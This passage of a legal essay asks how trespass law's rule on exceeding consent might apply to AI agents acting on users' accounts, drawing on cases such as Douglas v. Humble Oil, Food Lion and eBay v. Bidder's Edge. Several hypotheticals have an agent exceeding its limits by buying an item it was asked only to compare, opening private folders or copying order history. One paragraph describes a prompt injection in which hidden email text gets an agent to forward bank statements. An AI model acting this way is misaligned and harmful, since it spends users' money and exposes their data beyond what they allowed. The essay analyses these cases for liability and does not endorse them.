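# Trespass law's rule on exceeding consent as a model for limiting what AI agents do on a user's accounts

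## Trespass, consent and how AI agents use accounts

Trespass is the common-law wrong of entering or interfering with another person's property without permission. Its two main branches are trespass to land and trespass to chattels, which are movable things such as cars, dogs and computers. Permission normally defeats either claim, but only for acts that the permission covers. For example, a guest allowed only in the kitchen trespasses by searching the bedroom. Since the 1990s American courts have applied trespass to chattels to computers, which makes it relevant to AI agents, since they also act by permission. An AI agent is software built on a language model that takes actions for a user, often on the user's accounts with shops, banks, email services and other platforms.

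Suppose a user gives an AI agent access to a shopping account and asks it to compare the prices of three coffee machines. The agent finds that one is on sale until midnight and buys it with the card that the shop keeps on file. The user had permitted the access and asked for the comparison, and the shop's computers accepted the order as usual, but the purchase went beyond what the user had permitted. Property law has long had a rule for visitors who exceed their permission, and the question is how much of that rule carries over to software.

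In law, an agent is a person or company that acts for another, called the principal, and "legal agent" has that meaning here. An AI agent is not a legal person and nobody can sue it, so any liability for the coffee machine has to fall on a person or company, in practice the user or the AI company that builds or runs the software.

### License, scope and revocation

A license is permission to enter or use property in a way that would otherwise be a trespass. The owner can give it in words or by conduct, as a shop does when it opens its doors. In *CompuServe Incorporated vs. Cyber Promotions, Inc*, a dispute over junk email, the federal judge James Graham (1997) found "at least a tacit invitation" for anyone on the internet to send mail to CompuServe's subscribers through its computers. Most online permissions are tacit to some degree; for example, few online shops tell each visitor that they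 may load the page.

The rules on consent are usually cited from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, which sets out American judge-made law in numbered sections with comments. Its publisher, the American Law Institute, is a private body of judges, practising lawyers and professors, so courts may decline to follow it. Graham used it because Ohio law had not settled the question before the court. The institute is now gradually replacing it, and Morinigo, writing for the institute, expects the newer volumes to supersede it entirely. Newman and Smith (2024), in *Capturing Intangibles in a Property Restatement*, reported that the members had approved new sections on trespass to land, while those on conversion, a related wrong, were still in draft. The older text still matters here because judges used it to apply trespass law to computers.

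Section 892A of the Second Restatement states the general rule that someone who effectively consents to another's conduct cannot recover damages for it in tort, the branch of law that deals with civil wrongs. The consent must be to that particular conduct or to substantially the same conduct. If the person giving consent restricts it by time, area or in some other way, it is effective only within those limits and is no defence for conduct that exceeds them. The scope of consent is the set of acts, places, times and purposes that a permission covers. A limit on purpose can matter as much as a limit on time. For example, someone who lends a car for a drive to the repair shop has not consented to its use for a weekend at the coast.

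"Substantially the same conduct" leaves room for argument. Buying a coffee machine is clearly not the same as comparing coffee machines. But an AI agent might put each machine in the basket to see the delivery charge, or sign the user up for a newsletter to see a member's price, and it is unclear whether an instruction to compare prices covers either step. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity, South (2025) traces this difficulty to the form of the instructions. Ordinary software works from button clicks and completed forms, which leave a clear record of what the person agreed to. An AI agent may have to work out the limits of its task from a typed sentence, a forwarded email thread, a scanned invoice or a voice message, so the scope of consent is a matter of interpretation even before anyone has done anything wrong.

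A limit on what a permission covers is also different from a condition on the whole permission. Chadha's *Conditional Consent* draws this distinction for morally valid consent in general: a person can waive some claims and keep others, or can make waiving any claim at all depend on a condition. "Compare prices, but don't buy" is a limit. If the AI agent buys something, it had permission for the comparison but not for the purchase. "You may use my account only if you keep no copy of my order history" can be read as a condition. On that reading, an AI agent that keeps a copy had no permission for anything it did in the account. Users seldom make clear which they mean, so it can be unclear whether one violation means the agent lacked permission for the whole session or only for that step.

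Revocation is the withdrawal of permission already given. Under § 892A(5), it generally ends the consent's effect, though a contract, for example, can make permission irrevocable. Graham relied on Ohio cases in which a business open to the public can still tell a particular visitor to leave, on reasonable notice. Someone who carries on after losing permission commits a trespass from that point. Graham considered notice "crucial" to the intent that liability requires. Graham allowed that a policy posted somewhere on a network might not reach the people it is meant to bind, but the senders in that case knew that the service objected. With an AI agent, it is less obvious who has to receive the notice: the software that encounters a warning on a web page, the user, who may be asleep, or the AI company.

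### The elements of the two trespasses

Under § 158, as reproduced by The IT Law Wiki, a person is liable for trespass to land if he intentionally enters land in another's possession, causes a thing or a third person to enter it, remains there, or fails to remove a thing that he has a duty to remove. He is liable "irrespective of whether he thereby causes harm", so the possessor can sue someone who walks across a field and leaves no mark.

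Civil trespass requires little intent. According to the American Law Institute's *Trespass to Land and Intent Required for Trespass to Land*, an extract from a 2021 draft of the replacement text, the actor must intend to be on the land, or to put something there, but need not intend to violate anyone's rights or even know that the land is someone else's. A walker who reasonably mistakes a boundary therefore owes compensation for any damage, though the mistake would normally rule out punitive damages. Criminal trespass typically requires more, either knowledge that permission is missing or recklessness about it. A person who throws a ball on purpose, but does not intend it to reach the place where it lands, lacks even the intent needed for civil trespass. Much of how this rule applies to AI agents depends on whether starting one is more like walking onto someone else's land or like throwing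 the ball.

Trespass to chattels begins in a similar way and then adds a hurdle. Section 217, as the law-school handout *Restatement 2d on Torts* prints it, covers two kinds of intentional conduct: dispossessing another of the chattel, and using or "intermeddling with" a chattel in another's possession. Section 218 then makes the actor liable "if, but only if" at least one of four things is true:

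- the actor dispossesses the other person of the chattel;
- the chattel loses condition, quality or value;
- the possessor loses the use of it for a substantial time;
- the possessor suffers bodily harm, or harm comes to some person or thing in which the possessor has a legally protected interest.

Apart from outright dispossession, each item on the list is a kind of harm or loss. In *Glidden v. Szybiak*, a 1949 New Hampshire case, a dog's owners tried to defeat a claim by arguing that the plaintiff had trespassed against the dog by pulling its ears. The argument failed because the dog was unhurt. Casebriefs' *Glidden v. Szybiak* explains that trespass to chattels does not carry nominal damages, the token sum a court awards when someone has infringed a right without causing loss. Graham cites a similar Arizona case, in which a two-minute search of a man's truck neither dispossessed him of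 it nor deprived him of its use for a substantial time. English law is less settled, and some lawyers there think a person can sue for interference with goods without proving damage.

A comment to § 218, which Graham quotes at length, explains why the law treats land and chattels differently. The possessor of a chattel has an interest in nobody touching it, but the privilege of using reasonable force to protect the chattel sufficiently protects that interest, so a lawsuit is for cases where something more is at stake. Graham applied this reasoning to computers and held that technical self-help, such as filtering out unwanted messages, is particularly appropriate there and that owners should exhaust reasonable measures before they sue.

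For AI agents, this difference over harm is the most important one. Suppose a user sends an AI agent into an email account to find a flight confirmation, and the agent also opens a folder of medical letters, then closes it without changing anything. If the inbox is like a house, the agent has entered a room that was off limits, which is a trespass even without harm. If the inbox is like movable property, such as a dog or a truck, the user must show a loss to have a claim, and loss of privacy does not obviously fit § 218.

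The trespass sections that deal with harm also overlap with conversion, which covers more serious interference with goods. The two differ mainly in the damages a plaintiff can recover. According to *What Constitutes Conversion* (2022), a reproduction of Restatement commentary, a plaintiff in trespass recovers for damage to the chattel or to the interest in possessing and using it, which is usually less than the chattel's full value, whereas a plaintiff in conversion can recover the full value. A standard textbook that Graham quotes calls trespass to chattels "a little brother of conversion".

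Under Section 256, a person who has consent to use a chattel loses the protection of that consent when they exceed it, and is liable for harm the chattel suffers during that use. Graham writes, "The use of personal property exceeding consent is a trespass." This leaves out the harm, so someone who read only that sentence could think that exceeding consent is enough for liability.

The owner does not always have to prove carelessness. In *Maynard v. James*, a Connecticut case, a car's owner had left it at a garage, and someone drove it out into the street, which the court called "a wholly unauthorized use". The garage was a bailee, meaning someone who holds another's goods under an agreement. A bailee is liable for damage during a use that the agreement did not expressly or implicitly authorize, even if the damage was a pure accident. Not having to prove carelessness is a large part of the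 rule's appeal as a model for AI agents. A user who asked for a comparison and got a purchase could prove it with the instruction and the receipt, whereas proving that the AI company designed its software negligently would take experts and access to the company's records.

Even that depends on which side has to prove whether the defendant had permission. The institute's draft on trespass to land treats permission as a defence, which ordinarily leaves it to the visitor to raise. For computers, the test in the Internet Law Treatise's *Trespass to Chattels* requires the plaintiff to establish that the defendant interfered with the computer system intentionally and without authorization, and that the unauthorized use caused damage. Under that test, gaps in a vague instruction count against the plaintiff. This could decide a case where the only full record of the instruction is on the AI company's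 servers.

### How an AI agent reaches an account

An AI agent can get into the coffee-machine account in several ways, which differ in what the platform can see and what the software can technically do.

The simplest way to give an AI agent access to an account is through the user's own browser. The user has already signed in to the shop, and the agent, running as part of the browser or as an add-on, reads the page, clicks and types in the same session. The shop receives the agent's requests from the user's usual computer, under the user's name. The session has no separate permissions for comparing products and buying them, so the agent can do whatever the user could do by hand.

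A shared password has much the same effect, except that the AI agent can sign in from anywhere at any time. The password opens the whole account, and the user's narrower instruction exists only in the conversation with the AI agent. Platforms often forbid users to share passwords, so the user can breach the platform's terms by sharing one, before the AI agent has done anything.

An access token is a credential that lets software use an account without the password. The user typically goes to a page on the platform's own site that lists what the software is asking to do, and approves the request. The platform then issues a token that covers those actions. South describes this arrangement, which uses a standard called OAuth, as the primary way for consumers to delegate authority over services such as email, social media and financial data. The token lets a computer check part of the scope of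 the user's consent. If the token had covered only reading prices, the order for the coffee machine would have failed.

The AI agent may also run on the AI company's own servers, working through a browser or sending requests directly from program to program. It still needs a session, a password or a token, but its requests may come hours after the user gave the instruction. When the software runs on the user's laptop, an AI company can argue that the user is the one using the shop's computers and that the company merely supplied a tool. That argument is harder to make when the company's own hardware sends the requests.

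In several of these arrangements, the platform cannot tell the AI agent from the user. South calls this impersonation and says that AI agents that operate web pages directly, such as OpenAI's Operator, bypass the controls that platforms have built for software. Tokens only partly solve the problem, because platforms often log a request that an AI agent makes with a user's token as if the user had made it. South proposes a token that names both the user who delegated the authority and the AI agent using it. For web browsing, a proposal called Web Bot Auth would have AI agents attach a cryptographic signature to their requests, identifying the service behind them. Until such methods are in general use, a platform that wants to exclude AI agents or set conditions on their access may not know when one is using it. A user who disputes a purchase may also find that the platform's records show only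 the user's own name.

### Three permissions

An AI agent's use of an account involves at least three permissions, which can conflict.

| Permission | Where to find its terms | In the coffee-machine example |
|---|---|---|
| User to AI agent | Instructions, settings, answers to the AI agent's requests for approval | Compare three machines |
| Platform to user | The account's terms of service and the functions open to the account holder | Browse, order, pay with the stored card |
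| Platform to AI company | Rules on automated access, a developer agreement, or a letter refusing access | Possibly no terms at all, possibly a ban |

The purchase went beyond what the user had allowed, though the shop lets the user make such purchases, since it sells coffee machines to account holders. If the shop bans AI agents, even the price comparison the user wanted went beyond what the shop had agreed to, and the user's approval does not obviously make it permissible.

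In trespass, the consent that counts is that of whoever possesses the property. The shop possesses its servers and the user possesses a laptop, but nobody physically possesses the account, which is a set of records on the shop's machines together with a right to have the shop act on them. Newman and Smith, who are working on the institute's replacement text, point out that the property torts have traditionally applied to physical things. Someone who copies a file, unlike a thief who takes a bag, leaves the owner with the original. American courts have split over whether these torts cover anything electronic. New York's highest court recognized a claim for conversion of electronic data in 2007, but a California appeals court held in 2022 that copying electronic files without authorization was not a property tort. Newman and Smith would extend conversion only to cases where the owner loses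 all access. Their proposal might cover a user whom an AI agent locked out of an account, but it would not cover one whose agent bought an unwanted coffee machine.

As the law stands, trespass fits a platform's complaint about an AI agent on its servers better than it fits a user's complaint about a disobeyed instruction. The user in the example lost money, but the servers belong to the shop and the order didn't damage them. If the agent worked through the user's own browser, it used the user's laptop beyond the consent, but § 256 is about harm to the chattel, and the laptop is unharmed. The last item in § 218 is wider, and Graham read it generously enough to include damage to a company's goodwill with its customers, so a court might count an unwanted charge. That would be a stretch, and the California Supreme Court has since taken a narrower view of which harms count when the chattel is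 a computer. For the user, the rule is useful mainly as a model of permission with limits and responsibility for what happens outside them.

### Five questions for each case

The same five questions apply to all of the following disputes, which concern a house, several companies' computers, a police database, a shopping site and a bank payment.

1. **What was the scope of the consent?** It may be a list of acts, as with a token, or a purpose that someone has to infer from a sentence such as "compare these three".
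2. **Who set the scope?** The user, the platform and the AI company can each write terms, and the person whose terms count in trespass is the one in possession of the property.
3. **Did the claim require harm?** On the land model it does not. On the chattel model it usually does, and the kind of harm matters as well as the amount.
4. **How did the owner withdraw consent?** The owner may have told the visitor to leave, changed a password, cancelled a token or blocked a connection, and each reaches a different party at a different speed.
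5. **Whose intent counted?** Both trespasses require intentional conduct, and an AI agent's purchase may be one that neither the user nor anyone at the AI company had in mind.

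## Douglas v. Humble Oil: a house key used for the wrong purpose

Douglas ran a service station in Klamath Falls, Oregon, under a contract with the Humble oil company, and had fallen behind on his payments. Preston, a Humble supervisor whose duties included collecting such debts, heard that Douglas was out of town and went to the station. The employee in charge there had a key to the Douglas family's house so that he could feed their pets. Preston asked him to open the house, and he did. Preston looked through the contents and took an adding machine, business records, repair records and credit-card applications.

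Douglas and his wife sued Preston and Humble for trespass and conversion. The defendants argued that there was no trespass because the employee had consented to the entry. Justice Goodwin of the Oregon Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Douglas v. Humble Oil & Refining Company* (1968). Nobody disputed that Douglas had let the employee use the key only to feed the pets, so the jury could find that Preston's entry was unauthorized and therefore a trespass. The employee "may also have been a trespasser", but that did not excuse Preston. The court did not ask whether Preston knew what the key was for, which fits the rule that a trespasser need only intend to enter.

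The jury had awarded compensation on both claims and punitive damages for the conversion. The trial judge struck the punitive damages, and the Oregon Supreme Court restored them. Humble's security agreement let it remove some business property if Douglas failed to pay. But Preston had taken things the agreement did not cover, and the agreement gave him no right to enter the family's living quarters as he did. A person who takes goods in the honest belief that he has a right to them owes compensation but not punitive damages. The jury did not have to believe that Preston thought he could search a private house without notice while the owners were away.

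The court also allowed compensation for distress, which is unusual in a trespass case, because Mrs. Douglas had come home to a ransacked house. It contrasted her case with that of someone whose car is towed from a parking lot, who ordinarily recovers nothing for being upset. If an AI agent opens a folder of medical letters while looking for a flight confirmation, distress may be the only harm the user suffers. A court could use *Douglas* to compensate the user, but it would first have to accept that an inbox is like a home.

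Preston got in by asking someone who had a key but no authority to admit him. A prompt injection attack can exploit an AI agent in a similar way. For example, an agent sorting a user's email might open a message with hidden text telling it to forward the user's bank statements. If the agent does so, the sender has obtained the statements through software that had access to the account but no authority to share them. On the reasoning in *Douglas*, the agent's compliance would give the sender no defence.

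### Hired horses and wrong roads

*Douglas* was an easy case on scope, because searching a house for business records has nothing to do with feeding pets. Scope is harder to judge when someone does more of the same thing the owner allowed. Courts often faced this problem in cases about hired horses.

In *Wheelock v. Wheelwright* (Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court, 1809), a man rode a horse beyond the place he had permission to go, and the horse died. Chief Justice Parsons held that riding past that place was a conversion, which made the rider liable for the horse's value. If the rider could prove that the horse already had a fatal illness, he owed only what a horse in that condition was worth. The owner still lost because he had sued for improper use of the horse, a different form of action, and the agreed facts contradicted his main allegation. The court left him free to sue again for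 conversion.

In 1822 the Tennessee Supreme Court distinguished using a hired horse carelessly from using it in a way the owner never allowed. A hirer who rides carelessly is still doing what the owner allowed, but one who rides to a different place, or harnesses a riding horse to a wagon, has converted the horse. The same distinction applies to AI agents. An agent asked to compare coffee machine prices does its task badly if it misreads a delivery charge and recommends the wrong machine, but it is doing a different task if it buys one.

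A hirer who took the wrong route by honest mistake could escape liability for conversion. In *Spooner v. Manchester* (1882), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court considered a man who took the wrong road while driving a hired horse back from Clinton to Worcester. He noticed after five or six miles, then took what seemed the best way home, through Northborough. The hire took place on a Sunday, which limited the claims the owner could bring, and there was no evidence of carelessness, so the result depended on whether the detour was a conversion. The court held that it was not because the man, though he drove there intentionally, had not meant to break the agreement or treat the horse as his own. The judges explained *Wheelock* as a case where the rider had gone too far on purpose.

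The court in *Spooner* did not excuse every honest mistake. Selling, hiring out or destroying another person's property is conversion even if the person who does it believes he has the right, because he is treating the property as his own. Less drastic acts are usually conversion only if the person intends to deprive the owner of the property, at least for a time. An AI agent that spends the user's money is loosely like a driver who sells the horse, and one that opens the wrong folder is like a driver who takes the wrong road. The analogy is loose because these courts were dealing with animals that could be hurt or lost, and because an intention to keep to the agreement is easier to find in a driver than in software.

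### What a door knocker permits

Douglas and the horse owners had agreed on limits in advance. Often the owner has said nothing, and a court has to work out the permission from custom. The leading modern discussion is in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Florida v. Jardines* (2013). Acting on an unverified tip, two detectives took a drug-sniffing dog to the front door of Joelis Jardines's house. The dog sat down at the base of the door, as it was trained to do where a scent was strongest. The police used this to get a warrant and found marijuana plants. The Court had to decide whether the visit to the porch was itself a search under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches. The majority decided this by asking whether the detectives had permission to be there.

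Justice Scalia, writing for a majority of five, began with the permission that custom gives any visitor to walk up the front path, knock, wait briefly and leave unless invited to stay. He wrote that "the Nation's Girl Scouts and trick-or-treaters" manage this without trouble. But a license is limited to a purpose as well as an area, and nobody invites strangers to the front door to conduct a search. In Scalia's example, a driver who lets an officer check the trunk for a body has not agreed to a search of the trunk for drugs.

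A purpose that exists only in someone's head is hard to prove. Scalia instead inferred the detectives' purpose from their behavior, since people who bring a trained dog to a door and let it explore the porch are plainly searching. That approach suits AI agents because a court could infer the purpose of a session from the pages the software opened and the buttons it pressed, without deciding whether software has intentions.

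Justice Alito, writing for the four dissenters, agreed that custom sets limits. A visitor must keep to the path and must not linger or come in the middle of the night. But the detective had kept to the path and stayed for only a minute or two, and the majority had found no case in which bringing a dog on a leash made a visitor a trespasser. Alito also thought the purpose test would forbid too much, since police who knock on a door to ask questions are usually there to gather evidence too, and the majority accepted that they may do this. *Jardines* is a constitutional case about the police, so it does not settle what one private person owes another, but the five-to-four vote shows that judges can disagree about what a visitor may do even in a setting as familiar as a front door.

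### Consent obtained by deception

Although purpose can limit a permission, American courts have not gone so far as to hold that a visitor who lies about their purpose has no permission at all. Two cases about the same television program show how unsettled the law is.

For a report on cataract surgery, ABC's *PrimeTime Live* sent seven people with hidden cameras to pose as patients at clinics in Wisconsin and Indiana. In the Seventh Circuit's *Desnick v. American Broadcasting Companies* (1995), Chief Judge Posner accepted that the clinics would have refused them entry had they known about the deception, but concluded that this was not a trespass. He pointed out that if every lie cancelled consent, a restaurant critic who concealed his identity would be a trespasser, and so would a dinner guest who pretended to be a friend. But a busybody who gets into a house by posing as a meter reader does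 commit trespass.

All of these examples involve deception, so deception cannot be what separates them. Posner answered that trespass protects the inviolability of property. A restaurant owner wants customers and gets one, whereas a homeowner wants a stranger in the house only to do a job such as reading the meter. The fake patients entered offices open to anyone who wanted an eye examination, filmed doctors talking to them about professional matters, and disrupted nothing. Posner conceded that the lines "are not bright".

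The same program sent two reporters, Lynne Dale and Susan Barnett, to work undercover at Food Lion supermarkets. They got their jobs with false résumés, worked for three weeks between them and secretly recorded about 45 hours of footage, some of it in the room where staff cut meat. A jury awarded $1,400 for fraud, $1 for disloyalty and $1 for trespass, along with more than $5.5 million in punitive damages, which the trial court cut to $315,000. The Fourth Circuit threw out the fraud verdict and with it all the punitive damages in *Food Lion, Incorporated v. Capital Cities/ABC, Inc* (1999). It upheld the other two awards, which left Food Lion with $2.

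On trespass, the court said it liked Posner's analysis, and it held that the false résumés had not cancelled Food Lion's consent. But Food Lion had let the reporters into the nonpublic parts of its stores to work for it. By filming there for ABC, they breached the duty of loyalty an employee owes an employer, and this wrongful act exceeded the permission. The court relied on a North Carolina case in which a woman, who said she had permission to enter her estranged husband's house, had a detective hide a camera in his bedroom ceiling.

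The clinics were open to prospective patients, while the meat room was closed to shoppers. That difference could reconcile the decisions, but it does not explain Food Lion's victory under Posner's own test, which is whether the visitor interfered with the ownership or possession of the property. The reporters did the work they were hired for, and a supervisor said that Dale would "make a good meat wrapper". They harmed the company's interest in having loyal staff, which has little to do with land. If breaking some other duty is enough to cancel consent to enter, trespass can cover many wrongs that Posner's test would exclude.

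Other courts are divided too. The Fourth Circuit cited a New York decision with facts close to those in *Desnick*, which held that a reporter who posed as a patient, with a false insurance card, could not rely on the consent she had obtained. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2005), a federal judge in Miami relied partly on the Fourth Circuit's *Food Lion* decision when sending a trespass claim against another undercover television program to trial.

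Both approaches matter for AI agents that conceal what they are. Amazon accuses the AI company Perplexity of this, saying it makes its agent's traffic look like an ordinary browser's. Under *Desnick*, a shop that wants customers and receives a customer's order through software is in much the same position as the restaurant visited by a critic. Under *Food Lion*, the disguise would matter less than what the agent did after it got in.

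An AI agent could compare the three coffee machines well and, in the same session, copy the user's order history for the AI company's own purposes. Like the reporters in *Food Lion*, it would have done the job while also serving someone else. Under the court's reasoning, the copying would exceed the user's consent, even if the user had no complaint about the comparison.

### From house keys to passwords

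In *Norms of Computer Trespass* (2016), law professor Orin Kerr applied the law of keys to computer accounts. He was writing about criminal statutes, chiefly the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US statute against unauthorized access to computers. The act does not define "without authorization". Kerr argued that the phrase's meaning has to come from shared attitudes about what counts as invading someone's private space, as in physical trespass law.

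Under Kerr's rule for keys, entry is authorized if it falls within the authority the owner delegated. Someone who finds a lost key in the street can open the door but has no permission to do so. Kerr also cited *Douglas* for the principle that a person given a key for one purpose trespasses by using it for another, and said the court held that the employee had trespassed in this way. In fact, the holding concerned Preston, and the court said only that the employee might also have been a trespasser, though its reasoning supports Kerr's principle.

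A shared password involves two delegations. The platform gives the user an account, and the user gives someone else the password. Kerr argued that the second person is authorized only while acting as the user's legal agent. The user's power to share has to be narrower than the platform's power to grant accounts, because otherwise one customer could admit any number of strangers and the platform's choice of account holders would not limit who gets access.

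Kerr's example of permitted sharing came from his own teaching. He set up a Gmail account where students could send their assignments, gave his assistant the password and asked her to collect them. She collected them as his legal agent, so her access was as lawful as his own would have been.

The contrasting example was the prosecution of Brian Rich. LendingTree, a mortgage business, sold lenders access to information about people who wanted loans. Rich's company bought a password to LendingTree's system and used it without paying LendingTree. In Kerr's view, Rich was acting for himself and not for a legitimate customer, so he was in the same position as someone who had stolen the password.

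Kerr called the seller an employee of one of LendingTree's customers. According to Rich's appeal brief, quoted in cyb3rcrim3's *LendingTree, Unauthorized Access and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2015), the seller was a part owner of that customer and had been paying a LendingTree employee for administrator passwords. This difference doesn't matter under Kerr's test, because Rich was acting for himself either way. Rich's lawyers argued that convicting people for using shared passwords would make a wife a criminal for checking her husband's email with his permission. Kerr's test avoids that result because she would be acting for him.

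No court adopted the agency test in Rich's case. In *United States v. Rich* (2015), the Fourth Circuit affirmed the conviction because the indictment alleged unauthorized access through "compromised" credentials, which was enough to charge an offence. The court declined to decide whether using a shared password violates the CFAA, and its opinion is not binding precedent. The test is therefore the proposal of one scholar, Kerr, who has since applied it to AI. In Reason's *AI Agents and the CFAA*, he restated it as the right way to approach shared passwords in Amazon's suit against Perplexity.

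An AI agent cannot be a legal agent, so the test needs some adjustment. One possibility is to treat the AI company as the user's legal agent. Another is to treat the software as a tool, so that whatever it does on the account is the user's own act. Kerr took the second view of simpler programs when discussing CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated traffic. He wrote that a request from a bot is "still ultimately a request from a person". That is reasonable for a program that buys concert tickets because its owner set it to do so. In the coffee machine example, this view would make the unwanted purchase the user's own order, and the question of exceeding consent would never come up.

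Kerr's two examples also leave out someone who tries to act on another person's behalf but goes beyond the task given. The assistant did what he asked, and Rich pursued his own profit. Suppose the assistant, while collecting the assignments, had also granted a student an extension because she thought Kerr would approve. The purchase of the coffee machine is the same kind of case, since the AI agent bought it for the user. Both acts pass if the test is whose interests the person was serving, but fail if the test is the limited purpose in *Douglas*. Criminal liability would be unlikely in either case, because Kerr reads the CFAA as requiring the person to know, or at least hope, that the access goes beyond the authority given.

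### What "feed the pets" leaves out

Douglas did not have to tell his employee to stay out of the desk drawers, because both already knew most of what a request to feed the pets means. Someone asked to feed a family's pets understands that this includes switching on the lights and looking for the can opener, and probably calling a vet if the cat is ill, but not reading the mail, having friends over or letting in a creditor.

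Kerr made a similar point by imagining a Martian who arrives on Earth with no experience of human social life. The rules about who may enter which building, and how, would seem arbitrary to it. Kerr thought judges faced with computers are somewhat like the Martian, because online customs have not had time to settle.

An AI agent is better informed than the Martian because its model was trained on a great deal of human writing. If someone asked it whether a pet sitter may read the mail, it would very likely say no. But an agent that can state a rule when asked may still break it in the middle of a long task, and researchers have begun to measure how often AI agents exceed their instructions.

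Visitors to a house can also tell from the building itself where they may go. Kerr observed that people know what doors, windows and chimneys are for, so they know which one to enter through. Someone feeding the cat can see that a bedroom door is closed. An AI agent on a shop's website has no such cue, because the "buy now" button looks the same whether the user has allowed it to buy or only to compare products.

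It is also unclear whether people agree about computers as they do about houses. Kerr reported a survey in which Matthew Kugler gave 593 American adults the facts of several computer-access cases and asked how far each person had been authorized, from one (not at all) to six (very much). Even checking the weather on a work computer for personal reasons received an average rating of only 2.32. Yet 60 percent thought the employee deserved no punishment, and another 32 percent thought the penalty should be something like a parking ticket. The survey was about people using computers, years before AI agents were common, but it suggests that asking the public what is "authorized" will not produce usable limits.

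A court judging an AI agent afterwards has an easier task than the agent had. The court can ask what a sensible human assistant would have understood by the same instruction. By that standard, an instruction to compare prices probably covers putting each coffee machine in the basket, since this costs nothing and is easy to undo. Signing the user up for a newsletter is more doubtful, because it gives the shop something the user may not want it to have.

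This standard works less well where the AI agent can do things that a human assistant could not. A person asked to find a flight confirmation would search for the airline's name and open a few messages. An AI agent might read ten years of email in minutes, and custom offers little guidance on that because until recently no assistant could do it. Justice Kagan's separate opinion in *Jardines* comes closest to the problem. She compared the dog to a stranger who stands on the porch and looks through the windows with very powerful binoculars. The homeowner had given the public permission to come to the door, but on the assumption that visitors would look with the naked eye.

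## CompuServe, eBay and Intel: trespass by automated use of computers

The rule on exceeding consent reached software in the 1990s, when companies sued to keep other people's programs off their machines. In an early case, a program repeatedly dialled a California phone company, Thrifty-Tel, in search of codes that would give free calls, and tied up the system so that some subscribers could not get a line. A state appeals court held in 1996 that this could be a trespass to chattels, and regarded electronic signals as tangible enough to count as contact with the equipment, as the Supreme Court of California recounts in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). Once judges had accepted that signals could count as contact, a company could sue over unwanted email or an unwanted visit to its website, though it still had to prove harm.

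### CompuServe: email after a warning

Cyber Promotions, run by Sanford Wallace, emailed advertisements to hundreds of thousands of people at a time, many of them subscribers to the online service CompuServe. Around October 1995 CompuServe told Wallace to stop using its computers for this, but the volume of mail went up. CompuServe then installed filters, which Cyber Promotions got past by falsifying the sender's address and making its computers look like someone else's.

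Graham gave two reasons why Cyber Promotions had no permission. First, CompuServe had revoked it. Second, Cyber Promotions had exceeded the scope of CompuServe's consent. CompuServe had posted a policy online that barred unsolicited email from its equipment, and Graham treated this as an express limit on its invitation to the public. But Graham doubted whether a posted policy reaches the people it is meant to bind, so a platform that objects to an AI agent would do better to write to the AI company than to rely on its own terms of service.

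CompuServe also had good evidence of harm. The mail took up disk space and processing power, and the false addresses added to the load because CompuServe's machines had to store undeliverable messages and try to return them to senders that did not exist. Subscribers paid by the minute, so they were paying to delete advertisements. CompuServe received about 9,970 complaints about junk email in November 1996, compared with about 200 the previous year, and many subscribers closed their accounts. Graham counted both the burden on the equipment and the lost goodwill as harm, and ordered Cyber Promotions to stop sending unsolicited advertisements to CompuServe addresses while the case continued.

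Graham had so much evidence of harm that he did not have to decide whether a sender who ignores a warning but causes no strain commits trespass.

### eBay: a crawler on a public site

Bidder's Edge ran a website where people could search more than a hundred auction sites at once. It used a crawler, a program that automatically loads and copies web pages, to fill its database. About 69 percent of the items in the database came from eBay.

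For a while eBay allowed this. In early 1998 it let Bidder's Edge list its auctions of Beanie Babies and Furbies, and in April 1999 it agreed orally to 90 days of crawling while the companies negotiated a license. They disagreed mainly about whether Bidder's Edge could search eBay's site only in response to a customer's request, as eBay wanted, or copy the listings continuously, which would make its own searches faster and let it alert customers to new items. When the talks failed, Bidder's Edge stopped at eBay's request, but it started again in November 1999 after learning that rival sites were still listing eBay's auctions. eBay sent a letter calling this a trespass and blocked 169 internet addresses, but Bidder's Edge sent its requests through proxy servers, which hide where a request comes from.

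In the spring of 2000, in *eBay, Inc. v. Bidder's Edge, Inc.*, the federal judge Ronald Whyte (2000) had to decide whether to bar Bidder's Edge from crawling eBay's site until trial. The crawler made about 100,000 requests a day, which by eBay's figures was between 1.11 and 1.53 percent of the load on its listing servers.

Whyte rejected Bidder's Edge's argument that nobody can trespass on a website open to the public, reasoning that eBay's servers are private property, "conditional access to which eBay grants the public". eBay did not generally permit automated access, and it published a file telling crawlers to stay out. Whyte added that even if Bidder's Edge had permission to make individual searches, it exceeded that permission by making them repeatedly, like a robot. This extension of scope matters for AI agents because an act permitted once may fall outside the permission when software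 repeats it thousands of times. It was not clear that Bidder's Edge had accepted eBay's user agreement, but Whyte thought this made no difference after eBay's explicit warnings.

eBay had more trouble showing harm. It claimed between $45,323 and $61,804 for ten months of crawling, which it calculated as Bidder's Edge's share of the cost of running the whole system. Whyte thought the calculation was flawed because it did not show that the crawler had added to eBay's costs. eBay also could not link any breakdown to the crawler, partly, it said, because Bidder's Edge had destroyed server logs. eBay's lawyers compared the crawler to an army of 100,000 robots sent each day to check prices in a competitor's store. Whyte replied that the robots would make up less than 2% of the customers, and that the other customers would not see them.

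Whyte granted the order because he was persuaded that if Bidder's Edge could carry on, other auction search sites would do the same, and their combined load could slow eBay's system or bring it down. One of eBay's experts asked what would happen if 30 or 40 companies adopted the same business model. Whyte held that California law did not require eBay to wait for that to happen. The order barred Bidder's Edge from using any automated program to copy eBay's auction database without written permission, and required eBay to post a $2 million bond in case the order later proved wrong. Bidder's Edge could still collect the information by hand.

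Under the cumulative-load argument, a defendant's liability oddly depends on what others would do if the court ruled in the defendant's favor. The argument also requires some evidence that these others exist. In a case decided the same year, Ticketmaster sued Tickets.com, which had used software to copy event details from Ticketmaster's site. The judge found that the use was very small and that no large group of similar companies was waiting to do the same, so the trespass claim failed.

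Whyte also reasoned more broadly that eBay could not itself use whatever capacity the crawler was using, however little, and that the law recognizes no right to use another person's property. Taken alone, this reasoning would make every unwanted request a trespass, since every request uses some capacity. A federal magistrate judge read *eBay* that way in 2001, in a dispute between Oyster, which owned a software system, and Forms Processing, a data-entry company. The judge let a trespass claim proceed without evidence that the copying had obstructed the claimant's system.

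### Intel: six mailings and no damage

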